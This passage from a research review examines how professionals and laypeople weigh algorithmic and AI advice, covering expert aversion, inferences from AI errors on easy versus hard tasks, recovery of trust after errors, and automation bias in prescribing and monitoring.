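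Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals' reluctance made their forecasts less accurate. They measured error with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast, 2 for the worst, and 0.5 for someone who answers 50% to everything. The online participants were more accurate than the professionals when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it was labeled as coming from humans.

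This is the weakest of the experiment's results, because the advice was not very good. It scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on the cyber attack, for an average of 0.68. If someone had started at 50% on all three questions and moved halfway towards the advice, their average score would have gone from 0.50 to 0.55, which is slightly worse. The advice could still have helped people whose first forecasts were further off. But there were only three events, and two were very close calls. Tesla missed the target by 3,770 cars, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline.

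### Doctors

Doctors are in some ways a better test, because researchers can give them realistic cases from their own work. Pálfi and colleagues asked 157 British general practitioners, with an average of 14 years' experience, to read descriptions of 20 hypothetical patients whose symptoms might suggest bowel cancer. For each one, the doctors estimated how many out of 100 such patients would have the disease. They then saw the estimate from QCancer, a real risk calculator, and could revise their own.

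The average weight of advice was 0.54, which Pálfi and colleagues describe as one of the highest in the literature. The doctors' first estimates differed from the calculator's by about 16 percentage points on average, and their final estimates by about 6. But they ended up near the middle, between their first estimate and the calculator's, in only 12% of cases. They ignored the calculator in 29% and adopted its number completely in 27%.

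Half of the doctors also read how the calculator worked. They learned that its designers had used the records of 2.5 million patients, and that it correctly distinguished cancer patients from others about 90% of the time. Reading this made no clear difference to how far they moved their estimates (0.4 percentage points, 95% interval −1.2 to 1.9).

The doctors also didn't dismiss the calculator when it strongly disagreed with them. For each extra point of distance between the two estimates, they moved their estimate about two thirds of a point further towards the calculator's, and this levelled off only slightly at large distances. In an earlier study that Pálfi and colleagues cite, 15 general practitioners saw actors playing patients, and the experienced ones said they ignored a cancer algorithm when it conflicted with their own judgement. Doctors' accounts of how they use algorithms may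 differ from what they actually do.

Pálfi and colleagues also report that doctors changed their estimates less when they were more certain of their first one, as shown by a narrower range around it. The analysis did not account for how far that first estimate was from the calculator's, so the result doesn't establish that confident experts resist advice. For example, a doctor who puts a patient's risk at 2% may give a narrow range of 1% to 4%, and if the calculator gives 1%, adopting its number changes her estimate by only one percentage point.

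The study had no lay participants, so it can't show whether doctors gave the calculator less weight than other people would have. It does show that people with long experience in a domain can still rely heavily on an algorithm. One possible reason is that the question was unfamiliar, since general practitioners often decide whether to refer a patient but may rarely have to estimate the risk as a percentage.

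Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared two levels of expertise in *Do as AI say*. They gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but half the participants read that the advice came from an AI system.

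| Result | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong whenever the advice was wrong | 28% | 42% |
| Right whenever the advice was wrong | 28% | 17% |
| Right on all eight cases | 13% | 4% |
| Right on half of the cases or fewer | 3% | 28% |

The radiologists did better than the other physicians when the advice was wrong, but this may only mean that they were better at reading X-rays. Nobody diagnosed the cases without advice, so some of the physicians who gave a wrong answer after wrong advice would have got it wrong anyway. The quality of the advice affected both groups about equally. Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better.

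Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI. Other physicians rated it 0.22 points lower, which was not a significant drop. Gaube and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion among experts, but the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. The label also had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses, and radiologists followed the AI's advice about as much as a colleague's.

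A later experiment with 222 physicians did not reproduce even the lower ratings. In Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, and radiologists rated it almost identically under the two labels. They were also about a third of a point more confident in their diagnosis, on a seven-point scale, when they thought the advice came from an AI.

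Other work in radiology suggests that skilled readers can rely on a computer too much. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes a reanalysis of data from 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without computer prompts. With the prompts, the 44 less discerning readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six most discerning found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult ones. Those six may have taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance, but six readers and 15 difficult cancers are a small sample.

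*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* summarises work that seems to contradict these results. Experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted a diagnosis they had already made. In the experiments by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists received the advice together with the X-ray, so they had no earlier diagnosis to defend. Experts may resist advice mainly when they have already reached a conclusion, though the general practitioners had also reached one and still shifted their judgments a long way towards the advice.

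### Ability and aversion in an IT department

Allen and Choudhury argue that experience makes people better at judging whether an algorithm's advice is right, but also more averse to following it. They expect this ability to grow quickly at first and then level off, and the aversion to be strongest among the most experienced. An algorithm should therefore help people with moderate experience the most.

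One study tested this with 153 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. They spend about a quarter of their day on "tickets", requests for help with problems such as forgotten passwords. The company has more than 7,000 sets of instructions for recurring problems, and workers often need half an hour to find the right one. A new tool compared the text of a ticket with the instructions and listed the most likely matches. After the worker chose one and checked details such as the server address, the tool carried out the steps.

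Most workers had four hours to solve eight tickets in random order, four by hand and slightly altered versions of the same four with the tool. The tool's top recommendation was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the workers this. They could also "release" a ticket for someone to solve by hand later, in which case it counted as unresolved.

Overall, the tool made almost no difference. Workers resolved 70% of tickets with it and 68% without it, but the results varied greatly with experience.

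| Years of IT experience | Effect of the tool on tickets resolved, all tickets | Effect of the tool, first appearances only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | −21 points | −29 points |
| More than 3, up to 6 | +16 points | −1 point |
| More than 6, up to 9 | +20 points | +21 points |
| More than 9 | −5 points (not significant) | +5 points (not significant) |

The last column leaves out tickets that a worker had already seen in the other format, so practice on the same problem can't affect it. Allen and Choudhury say this check confirms their main result, but the benefit for workers with four to six years' experience disappears. That leaves only the group with seven to nine years, about 26 people, as evidence for a benefit at intermediate experience. In the regression on the full sample, the tool helped most at around seven years.

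According to the tool's records, its top recommendation was right on 90% of the tickets, but workers selected the right instructions on only 80%. They rejected a correct top recommendation on 14% of the tickets. Workers would have chosen the right instructions more often by always picking the first item on the list, although they would still have had to check the details.

When a tool is this accurate, workers can easily lose more by rejecting its correct recommendations than they gain by correcting its errors. The tool gets ten out of 100 tickets wrong, so even a worker who corrects every error gains only ten tickets. If she also rejects a fifth of the correct recommendations, she loses 18. With a tool that was right only 60% of the time, the same worker would gain 40 tickets and lose 12.

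The most experienced workers rejected correct recommendations about as often as the newest workers, and more often than those with moderate experience. Allen and Choudhury think the two groups had different reasons. The newest workers released harder tickets, which took colleagues about nine minutes longer to solve than the tickets the new workers attempted. The most experienced workers released tickets that were no harder than the ones they attempted, so difficulty probably wasn't their reason.

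When workers did attempt a ticket with the tool, the more experienced ones were more likely to resolve it. Allen and Choudhury take this as a sign of what experienced workers could achieve without their aversion. This is weaker evidence, because workers chose which tickets to attempt and presumably favoured those they expected to solve.

In interviews, the newest workers said they couldn't tell whether a recommendation was right. They preferred to leave the ticket rather than risk having to undo a mistake. Experienced workers said the tool showed only a short label, which was not enough to judge whether the solution would disrupt connected systems. One with 13 years' experience said, "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook." Experienced workers also felt responsible for any damage.

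The tool both recommended a solution and carried it out, so experienced workers may have trusted the recommendation but not the execution. Allen and Choudhury acknowledge that they can't separate the two. They also couldn't assign experience at random, and workers at different levels received different tickets, although the same pattern appeared within the middle level alone. Everyone in the study was between 23 and 35, so even the most experienced workers were fairly young.

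### Studies that found no effect

Mahmud and colleagues asked 327 online participants to forecast the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, one month ahead. They saw an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. The participants then rated how familiar they were with predicting the index and how much they trusted algorithms.

Familiarity with the task had almost no relationship with trust (standardised coefficient 0.02, 95% interval roughly −0.18 to 0.22). Mahmud and colleagues note that two earlier studies, including a field experiment in a retail business, also found no significant relationship. A 2023 online survey of 160 people found no significant link between task familiarity and attitudes towards algorithms.

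In a further analysis, however, Mahmud and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with the task gave the algorithm's forecast significantly less weight, even though they trusted algorithms about as much as anyone else did. The study's null result therefore applies to trust and attitudes, not to reliance.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants with more investment expertise moved less towards an AI's advice on every behavioural measure, but gave the AI higher ratings for moral trust (*d* = 0.41). The analysis was exploratory, and only 88 participants counted as having high expertise, but it is another case where a trust questionnaire would have been misleading about behaviour. Gaube and colleagues' first experiment found the opposite mismatch, with lower ratings but no less reliance.

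Self-reported familiarity reflects how people see themselves, so it mixes knowledge with confidence. An overconfident person will tend both to say she understands the stock market and to ignore advice about it, so reported familiarity can be correlated with ignoring advice even if real experience has no effect. In the S&P 500 study, participants rated their familiarity after deciding what to do with the advice, and some may have chosen a rating that fitted their decision.

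Few of those participants were likely to be experts, since their average familiarity rating was 3.3 out of 7 and the study did not specifically recruit investors. We can learn something from it about differences between amateurs, but little about fund managers. Each person also made only one forecast, for an imaginary investment, so they lost no money by ignoring good advice.

The trust questions were also about algorithms in general. Someone may trust algorithms to plan routes and filter spam but doubt that anyone can forecast share prices, and that doubt would not appear in their answers.

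### Why knowledgeable people might hold back

Some of the reluctance may be justified confidence, since experts are often more accurate than novices and have less to gain from advice. But that doesn't explain why the security professionals also discounted advice outside their field, or why the baseball experts lost accuracy by discounting it and did worse than people who knew less. The IT workers, according to their records, also turned down many correct recommendations from a tool that was seldom wrong.

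Overconfidence fits these results better. It would make people discount advice from both humans and algorithms, and it could become a habit that experts carry into tasks they know nothing about. People can also be overconfident without any expertise. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tested overconfidence as a cause in three experiments. Participants used five facts about a prospective juror to judge whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. Few people have any experience of this task. If overconfidence leads people to neglect the equation even in such an unfamiliar task, as the paper's title implies, then neglect of algorithms may not be specific to experts.

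Experts may also have information that the algorithm lacks. A doctor can see that a patient looks ill, and an IT worker may know that restarting one server will disrupt another. In the study of general practitioners, the descriptions contained almost only facts that the calculator also used. The doctors therefore had little information of their own, and they gave the calculator a lot of weight. This fits the idea that having such information is an important reason experts discount algorithmic advice, but the study doesn't properly test it, because no group of doctors had extra facts.

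Accountability is the explanation that experiments are most likely to miss. A participant who misdiagnoses a hypothetical patient faces no complaint or lawsuit, which might explain why the doctors in these studies followed advice so readily. The experienced IT workers, who were using a tool from their own workplace, did talk about consequences, but they were interviewed after the experiment, and people don't always know why they acted as they did. Accountability can't be the only cause, because the security professionals had only a raffle at stake.

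The explanation with the least support is professional identity, the idea that experts reject algorithms because accepting them would diminish their standing. The IT workers described tickets as menial work and welcomed the tool, yet the most experienced still rejected much of its good advice. In Gaube and colleagues' later experiment, how strongly physicians identified with their profession was not clearly related to their accuracy or their ratings of the advice. That analysis did not test whether physicians who identified strongly reacted differently to the AI label, so it does not settle whether this explanation is right.

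Logg and colleagues' experiment best separates these explanations, because the same professionals judged tasks inside and outside their field and the advice had two labels. Its results suggest that neither domain knowledge nor private information is a full explanation, but they can't distinguish overconfidence from a professional habit of caution. Allen and Choudhury's experiment gives better evidence that workers wasted good advice, because each worker also solved tickets without the tool, but weaker evidence of why they did. A stronger test would combine the two designs and randomly vary whether professionals had a fact that the algorithm lacked and whether they would have to justify their decision to a superior.

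## What do people infer about an algorithm from its errors on easy and hard tasks?

People tend to assume that an algorithm finds the same tasks hard as they do. When it fails at something they find easy, they conclude that it is bad at harder things too. This is a reasonable way to judge another person, but it can mislead people about an algorithm whose strengths differ from theirs. The loss of trust after an error often fades if later advice is good, although the studies of this are small and short.

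### Why an easy error looks worse

Suppose a new colleague is equally likely to be strong or weak at arithmetic. A strong colleague gets 95% of easy sums and 50% of hard ones right, while a weak one gets 70% and 10% right. Seeing a single answer changes the odds that the colleague is strong a good deal.

| What the colleague does | Chance that she is strong |
|---|---|
| Gets a hard sum right | 83% |
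| Gets an easy sum right | 58% |
| Gets a hard sum wrong | 36% |
| Gets an easy sum wrong | 14% |

Unlike the colleague, a program may be equally accurate on sums that people find easy and sums they find hard. If a strong program gets 90% of both kinds right and a weak one gets 60%, the chance that the program is strong after one error is 20%, whichever kind of sum it got wrong. Someone who judges the program as they would the colleague would put that chance at 14% after an error on an easy sum, which is too harsh, and at 36% after an error on a hard one, which is too generous.

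Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested how people react to an automated aid's errors in two experiments where participants searched for targets. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it produced either misses or false alarms, on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult ones. People who saw the aid make errors on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they presumably needed it most. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

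People are also more likely to notice an error on an easy task. Someone who can plainly see a target knows the aid has missed it, but may never find out about an error on a difficult trial. To show that people draw a stronger conclusion from errors on easy tasks, an experiment has to make sure they notice both kinds of error.

### Expecting an AI to struggle where people do

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, did this by telling participants whether each answer was right. They use the term "human projection" for the assumption that whatever makes a task hard for people also makes it hard for an AI, and they express it as a weighted average:

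perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Someone with a λ of 0 correctly judges how difficult each problem is for the AI, and someone with a λ of 1 thinks each problem is as difficult for the AI as it is for people. If a problem's difficulty is 80 for people and 20 for the AI, a person with a λ of 0.5 will estimate its difficulty for the AI at 50.

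Their tasks were 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured how hard each problem was for people by the share of online participants who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot. ChatGPT solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person. It missed roughly a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

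Another 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems. Their average prediction was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But they expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, which overestimated its performance on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. A separate group predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and expected success to fall from about 85% on the easiest problems to 30% on the hardest.

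As tasks got harder, predictions for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as those for a person, perhaps because people treated ChatGPT as a human who is very good at maths. In line with this, among those predicting a person's answers, the most optimistic tenth gave predictions that fell about as steeply as the ones for ChatGPT. The shallower decline could also mean that people only partly assumed that what is hard for humans is hard for ChatGPT.

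Participants also saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem and revised their prediction for another. By the published estimates, an error on a typical easy problem lowered their prediction by about 5 percentage points more than an error on a typical hard one. A success on a hard problem raised it by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. The second problem was always hard, so people may have learned more from the hard success partly because the two problems were similar. But similarity would also make hard errors more informative than easy ones, and people reacted more strongly to easy errors. The result for errors is therefore better evidence of projection, even though the effect is smaller.

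There was no sign that people judged ChatGPT's errors on easy problems more harshly than a person's. The difficulty of the problem mattered about twice as much when a person made the error, but that difference could be due to chance.

### What projection can cost

Suppose a volunteer sorts 200 photographs from a wildlife camera. For half of them, she only has to say whether there is an animal in the picture, and she is right 95% of the time. For the other half, she has to name the species of a blurred bat, and she is right 50% of the time. A program is right 80% of the time on the first task and 90% on the second.

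| Who does what | Expected correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Volunteer finds animals, program names bats | 185 |
| Program does everything | 170 |
| Volunteer does everything | 145 |
| Program finds animals, volunteer names bats | 130 |

If the person sorting the photographs has never seen the program's results, she may well trust it to spot animals but identify the bats herself, which is the worst way to divide the work. If she then sees it miss an obvious fox, she may stop using it for anything. If she first sees it identify a difficult bat, she may leave everything to it, including the photographs she would have judged better herself. Each choice makes sense if the photographs that are hard for her are also hard for the program.

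Dreyfuss and Raux tested a similar situation with the maths problems. Participants chose 60 times whether a human or an AI should attempt a problem, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both "blue" and "green" problems, while humans were right 78% of the time on blue problems and 23% on green ones. Participants then chose who would attempt ten further problems of each colour.

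The best choice was humans for blue and the AI for green. Of the 59 participants who saw the AI with a name and a chatty, human-like presentation, 55% made this choice and 34% chose the AI for both colours. Of the 58 who saw it presented as a neutral "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% chose the AI for both colours. A human-like presentation seems to encourage people to assume the AI has human-like strengths and weaknesses.

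The mistake made little difference to the score, since the best strategy yields 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average and always choosing the AI yields 13.2. Most people also learned which problems to give to the AI and which to humans, even with the human-like version. Those who did not may have lacked the evidence, because participants saw only the result of the option they picked, so anyone who always picked the AI on blue problems never saw how well humans did on them.

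The same researchers ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real answers that were equally useless but differed in how understandable the mistake was. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Among participants who saw the less understandable mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. The less understandable mistakes also reduced actual use from 3.3% of participants to 1.3%, but these percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people.

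### From one answer to another

People do not draw conclusions from everything they see an AI do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements across 79 tasks, from law to logic puzzles. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate. Someone who sees a model solve a physics problem may expect it to manage simple arithmetic, but will probably conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

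When people do generalise, a more capable model can lead them to make more mistakes. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. Its user soon realises this and asks it 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its user concludes that it can do all maths and asks it 100 questions of each of the three types, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. If a wrong answer does more harm than that, the user is better off with the weaker model.

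Vafa and colleagues compared real language models and found that larger ones matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because people became overconfident after seeing a few good answers. The comparison used a statistical model of how people generalise, so it estimates users' behaviour rather than recording it.

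The tasks people find hard are sometimes also the ones on which an AI makes more errors. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and editing tasks. Nearly all the models made more errors on questions that people expected to be hard. Dreyfuss and Raux found a flat pattern instead, but their questions covered a much narrower range than these, which included additions with up to 100 digits.

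The models still made errors on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty and showed no clear improvement on easy ones. People were therefore right to expect these models to make more errors on hard questions, but wrong to assume that they would answer easy ones correctly. Newer models were also less likely than early ones to avoid a question they couldn't answer and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. People checking the answers to difficult questions often overlooked the errors.

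Those models are now outdated, and later ones fail less often at things people find easy. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* reports that o1-mini and GPT-5 made no errors on a reading task designed to be tricky. People who could not reread the statements did worse than a range of models.

The mismatch persists in newer models. In 2026, *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compared question difficulty for students and for newer models, using more than 3,200 questions from each of two exams. The correlations were 0.32 and 0.33, so difficulty for students accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in difficulty for models. The correlations may be low partly because strong models miss few questions, which leaves little variation to explain.

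Asking a model which questions it will get wrong may not help. The Decoder describes research in which models, including GPT-5, underestimated how hard test questions were for people and predicted their own errors barely better than chance.

People also carry their opinion of a system from one kind of task to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different accuracy on each. Each extra 10 points in people's rating of its accuracy at the end of one task went with an extra 3 to 4 points at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh with each task. This seems too strict, because someone who doesn't know how the tasks differ has some reason to expect a system that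 was good at one to be good at another. Still, this carryover means that errors in grammar checking could put someone off the same system's travel advice.

### Does the distrust last?

The studies so far suggest that distrust after an error fades when people keep seeing good advice, but can last when the algorithm's advantage is too small to notice. Most of the studies lasted a single session, so they can't show what happens over months of use.

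People's distrust of an algorithm may last after it makes an error. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a technical process with an aid that diagnosed faults, and found that the aid's failures affected trust more than its correct recommendations did. If errors affect trust more than successes do, an algorithm needs to give good advice several times to make up for one error. In Dietvorst and colleagues' admissions experiments, people also avoided a model after seeing its errors, but the experiments measured a single choice, so they don't show whether the avoidance lasted.

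*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people forgive an algorithm that gets better. The study asked 452 online participants to forecast the number of calls to a call centre. The advisor was either an "industry expert" or "prediction software". Some participants practised eight times without advice. Others saw the advisor's forecasts and the true numbers during practice, and the advisor's error either stayed around 5.5% or fell from 12% to under 5%. Everyone then made one paid forecast with advice.

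| What people had seen of the advisor | Weight of advice, human expert | Weight of advice, software |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Errors of a steady size | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Errors that shrank | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The weight people gave the software fell from 0.75 to 0.40 after they saw it make steady errors, while the weight they gave the expert did not fall, though the gap between the two after steady errors was only borderline significant. When the software's errors shrank over time, its weight was 0.64. The improving software's average error in practice was higher than that of the software with steady errors (6.3% compared with 5.5%), so people were responding to the improvement rather than the overall accuracy.

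The fall may have left people closer to the best weight, although Berger and colleagues describe it as algorithm aversion. In an earlier test, participants' own forecasts were off by 5.5% on average, the same as the steady advisor's. If the errors were unrelated, the ideal weight was about 0.5. People who knew nothing about the software gave it about 0.25 too much weight, and those who had seen its errors gave it about 0.10 too little.

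*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) found that people who received repeated advice did not penalize an algorithm more than an expert for a bad error. In the study, 87 people forecast river levels over ten rounds to decide how high to stack sandbags. Half received advice from an "algorithm" and half from an "expert". The first piece of advice was terrible, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their tokens. The later advice was good. The weight of advice changed by about the same amount in both groups from the first round to the second, then rose by about 0.3 more for the algorithm from the second to the tenth.

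With so few people, the immediate effect is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with a true difference of 0.25 in either direction. The screen also showed the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods, so participants could tell that the first mistake was unusual. And because the mistake came first, they had not yet received a run of good advice that would have made it disappointing.

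In the three-round experiment in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, 294 Korean adults with experience of investment funds read scenarios and rated their trust in the advisor on a seven-point scale. Trust fell sharply after the advisor made a bad recommendation in the second round. By the third round, it had recovered to 4.73 among people who received no explanation for the error, up from 4.55 at the start. Trust also rose from 4.60 to 4.88 among people who saw no error, so part of the increase was not recovery. Even so, the error left the no-explanation group only about 0.1 points further behind the no-error group than it had been at the start.

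People who received an explanation regained more trust between the second and third rounds, but they ended at 4.75, almost the same level as those without one. They must have trusted the advisor less just after the error, so the larger recovery is hard to attribute to the explanation. Trust also changed in a similar way for human and algorithmic advisors, so there is no evidence here that people forgive algorithms less. But participants were rating imaginary advice, and people with real losses might take longer to regain trust.

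In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) found more persistent rejection of advice. In their experiment, 88 students played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against other students. After each student chose a move, an algorithm suggested one based on patterns in the opponent's play. Always following the algorithm would have raised students' chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2%. Yet when its suggestion differed from their own choice, they rejected it about half the time, and slightly more often in the second half of the game than in the first.

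The more often the algorithm's advice would have won in the first five rounds, the less often players rejected it later (a correlation of −0.29). Players also rejected advice more often after bad early advice, but this link was clear only over 15 rounds or more. The algorithm's advantage was so small that players could learn almost nothing about its quality from five rounds, so they may have been reacting to luck. Some opponents were probably also more predictable than others, which would have made the algorithm better both early and late.

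| Result of the previous round | Rejected advice after following it | Rejected advice after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 21% | 55% |
| Draw | 28% | 56% |
| Loss | 33% | 39% |

Players who had rejected the advice treated a draw like a win, while those who had followed it were less satisfied with a draw. Gill and colleagues interpret this as people being stricter with the algorithm than with themselves. This double standard could keep people from returning to an algorithm, even though they could see in every round what its advice would have achieved.

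Players who were more familiar with algorithms in general rejected the advice less often. But the questionnaire that measured familiarity came after the game, and it asked both how much people knew about programming and how helpful they found recommendations in online shops and on streaming services. People who liked algorithms would have scored highly even if they knew little about them. When the opponent was another copy of the algorithm, players rejected the advice more often, and the link with familiarity disappeared.

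These studies disagree about whether people react too strongly to an algorithm's errors. Biswas and colleagues found that people changed their ratings of the AI only about half as much as probability theory recommends. For example, someone who is 80% confident in an AI, based on what feels like ten past answers, should lower her confidence to about 73% after one error (8 out of 11). At half that rate, she would lower it only to about 76%. If people learn this slowly, a single mistake would do little to reduce their trust in a good system, but a system they already distrust would also take longer to regain their trust. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that people can go on misjudging what an AI can do even after repeated use.

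## Does heavier reliance on complex tasks make decisions better or worse?

Heavier reliance on a program improves decisions when the program is more accurate than the person and the person can't tell when its advice is wrong. It makes decisions worse when the person would otherwise have caught the program's mistakes. Complex tasks probably make those mistakes harder to catch, but the few experiments that directly varied complexity produced conflicting results on how much it matters.

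Suppose two groups of loan officers each judge 100 applications with the help of a program that gives the correct recommendation for 80 of them. The first group overrides only wrong recommendations. The second can't tell which ones are wrong and overrides at random, so on average it gets fewer decisions right, even if it follows the program just as often.

| What the group overrides | Right decisions if it follows 80 recommendations | If it follows 90 | If it follows all 100 |
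|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong recommendations | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Recommendations at random | 68 | 74 | 80 |

Relying more on the program hurts people in the first row and helps those in the second. If a task becomes so hard that people move from the first row to the second, their best response is to follow the program every time, but they will still get only 80 decisions right instead of 100. So people can rely on the program more and do worse on a complex task, even if relying on it more was sensible.

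Most people fall somewhere between the two rows. In an art task described in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), laypeople who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). This suggests that they differed mainly in how willing they were to follow the AI, and less in how well they could spot its mistakes.

### Automation bias

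Automation bias is the failure to notice or correct an automated aid's mistakes. Researchers distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid gave no warning, from commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong warning or recommendation. Judge-advisor experiments can't produce omission errors, because the participant always receives advice.

Much of the early research concerned pilots and control-room operators, who do several tasks at once. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, questioned whether a second task is necessary. They screened 890 papers published between 1983 and 2015 and kept 40, six of them from health care. They then rated how complex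 it was to verify the aid's output in each task, which is close to what other papers call verification cost.

Lyell and Coiera's review found automation bias even in people who had only one task. These tasks usually involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the aid's output was complex to verify. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people overrelied less when they could easily check the route. But the review compares different studies, and tasks that are complex to verify usually differ from simple ones in many other ways. Few of the reviewed studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

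Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, varied the complexity of monitoring within their studies. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching an automated system for failures. In the less complex version, they watched dials with the critical zones marked, while in the more complex version they read raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading.

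Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to cover the same two studies. It reports that people monitored less well when the display was more demanding, and that their monitoring of highly reliable systems got worse as they gained experience with them. In the second study, the automation failed only once in three sessions. People who trusted the automation more were worse at monitoring it.

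The effect of the display is weak evidence of automation bias, since raw numbers are harder to monitor than marked dials whatever a person thinks of the automation. The decline in performance with experience is stronger evidence, because practice usually improves performance. People had presumably learned that the system almost never failed and watched it less closely. But this was experience with a particular system, so we can infer little from it about operators who know a lot about flying.

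### Complexity in electronic prescribing

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports the most direct test of complexity. In it, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed medicines for nine invented patients. One medicine on each patient's list was clearly dangerous for that patient. Simple scenarios had three medicines and three other facts, such as an allergy or a test result, while complex ones had eight medicines and nine other facts. If any two items could conflict, a simple scenario had 15 pairs to consider and a complex one had 136.

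The program warned about the dangerous medicine in a third of the scenarios. In another third, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one. It was switched off for the rest. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could look up any medicine in a built-in drug reference.

| Share of students who made the mistake | Simple scenario | Complex scenario |
|---|---|---|
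| Prescribed the dangerous medicine, no alerts | 46% | 48% |
| The same, correct alerts | 8% | 9% |
| The same, wrong alerts | 79% | 75% |
| Left out a safe medicine, no alerts | 3% | 13% |
| The same, correct alerts | 4% | 10% |
| The same, wrong alerts | 69% | 64% |

Wrong alerts raised the share of students who prescribed the dangerous medicine by 33 percentage points in simple scenarios and 27 in complex ones, so they did no more harm in complex scenarios. Based on the p-value for the difference between the two wrong-alert conditions (0.46), complexity is unlikely to have added more than about seven points to the error rate. Interrupting the students with a dose calculation also made no significant difference.

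These figures also give a rough idea of how accurate the alerts would have to be to do more good than harm. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the program would have to be right in about 73% of simple scenarios and 65% of complex ones. If only dangerous prescriptions count, about 47% and 41% would be enough. These estimates assume that students would respond to alerts the same way however accurate the program was. That is doubtful, because people tend to catch a smaller share of a system's mistakes when the system is very accurate.

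Lyell and colleagues suspect that their two levels of complexity were too similar, because students without alerts missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines at both levels. They may be right, but students found the complex scenarios more mentally demanding and took about twice as long on them. The experiment may therefore have varied complexity while keeping the difficulty of spotting the dangerous medicine roughly constant. If so, adding elements to a task does not increase automation bias unless it also makes people more likely to be wrong.

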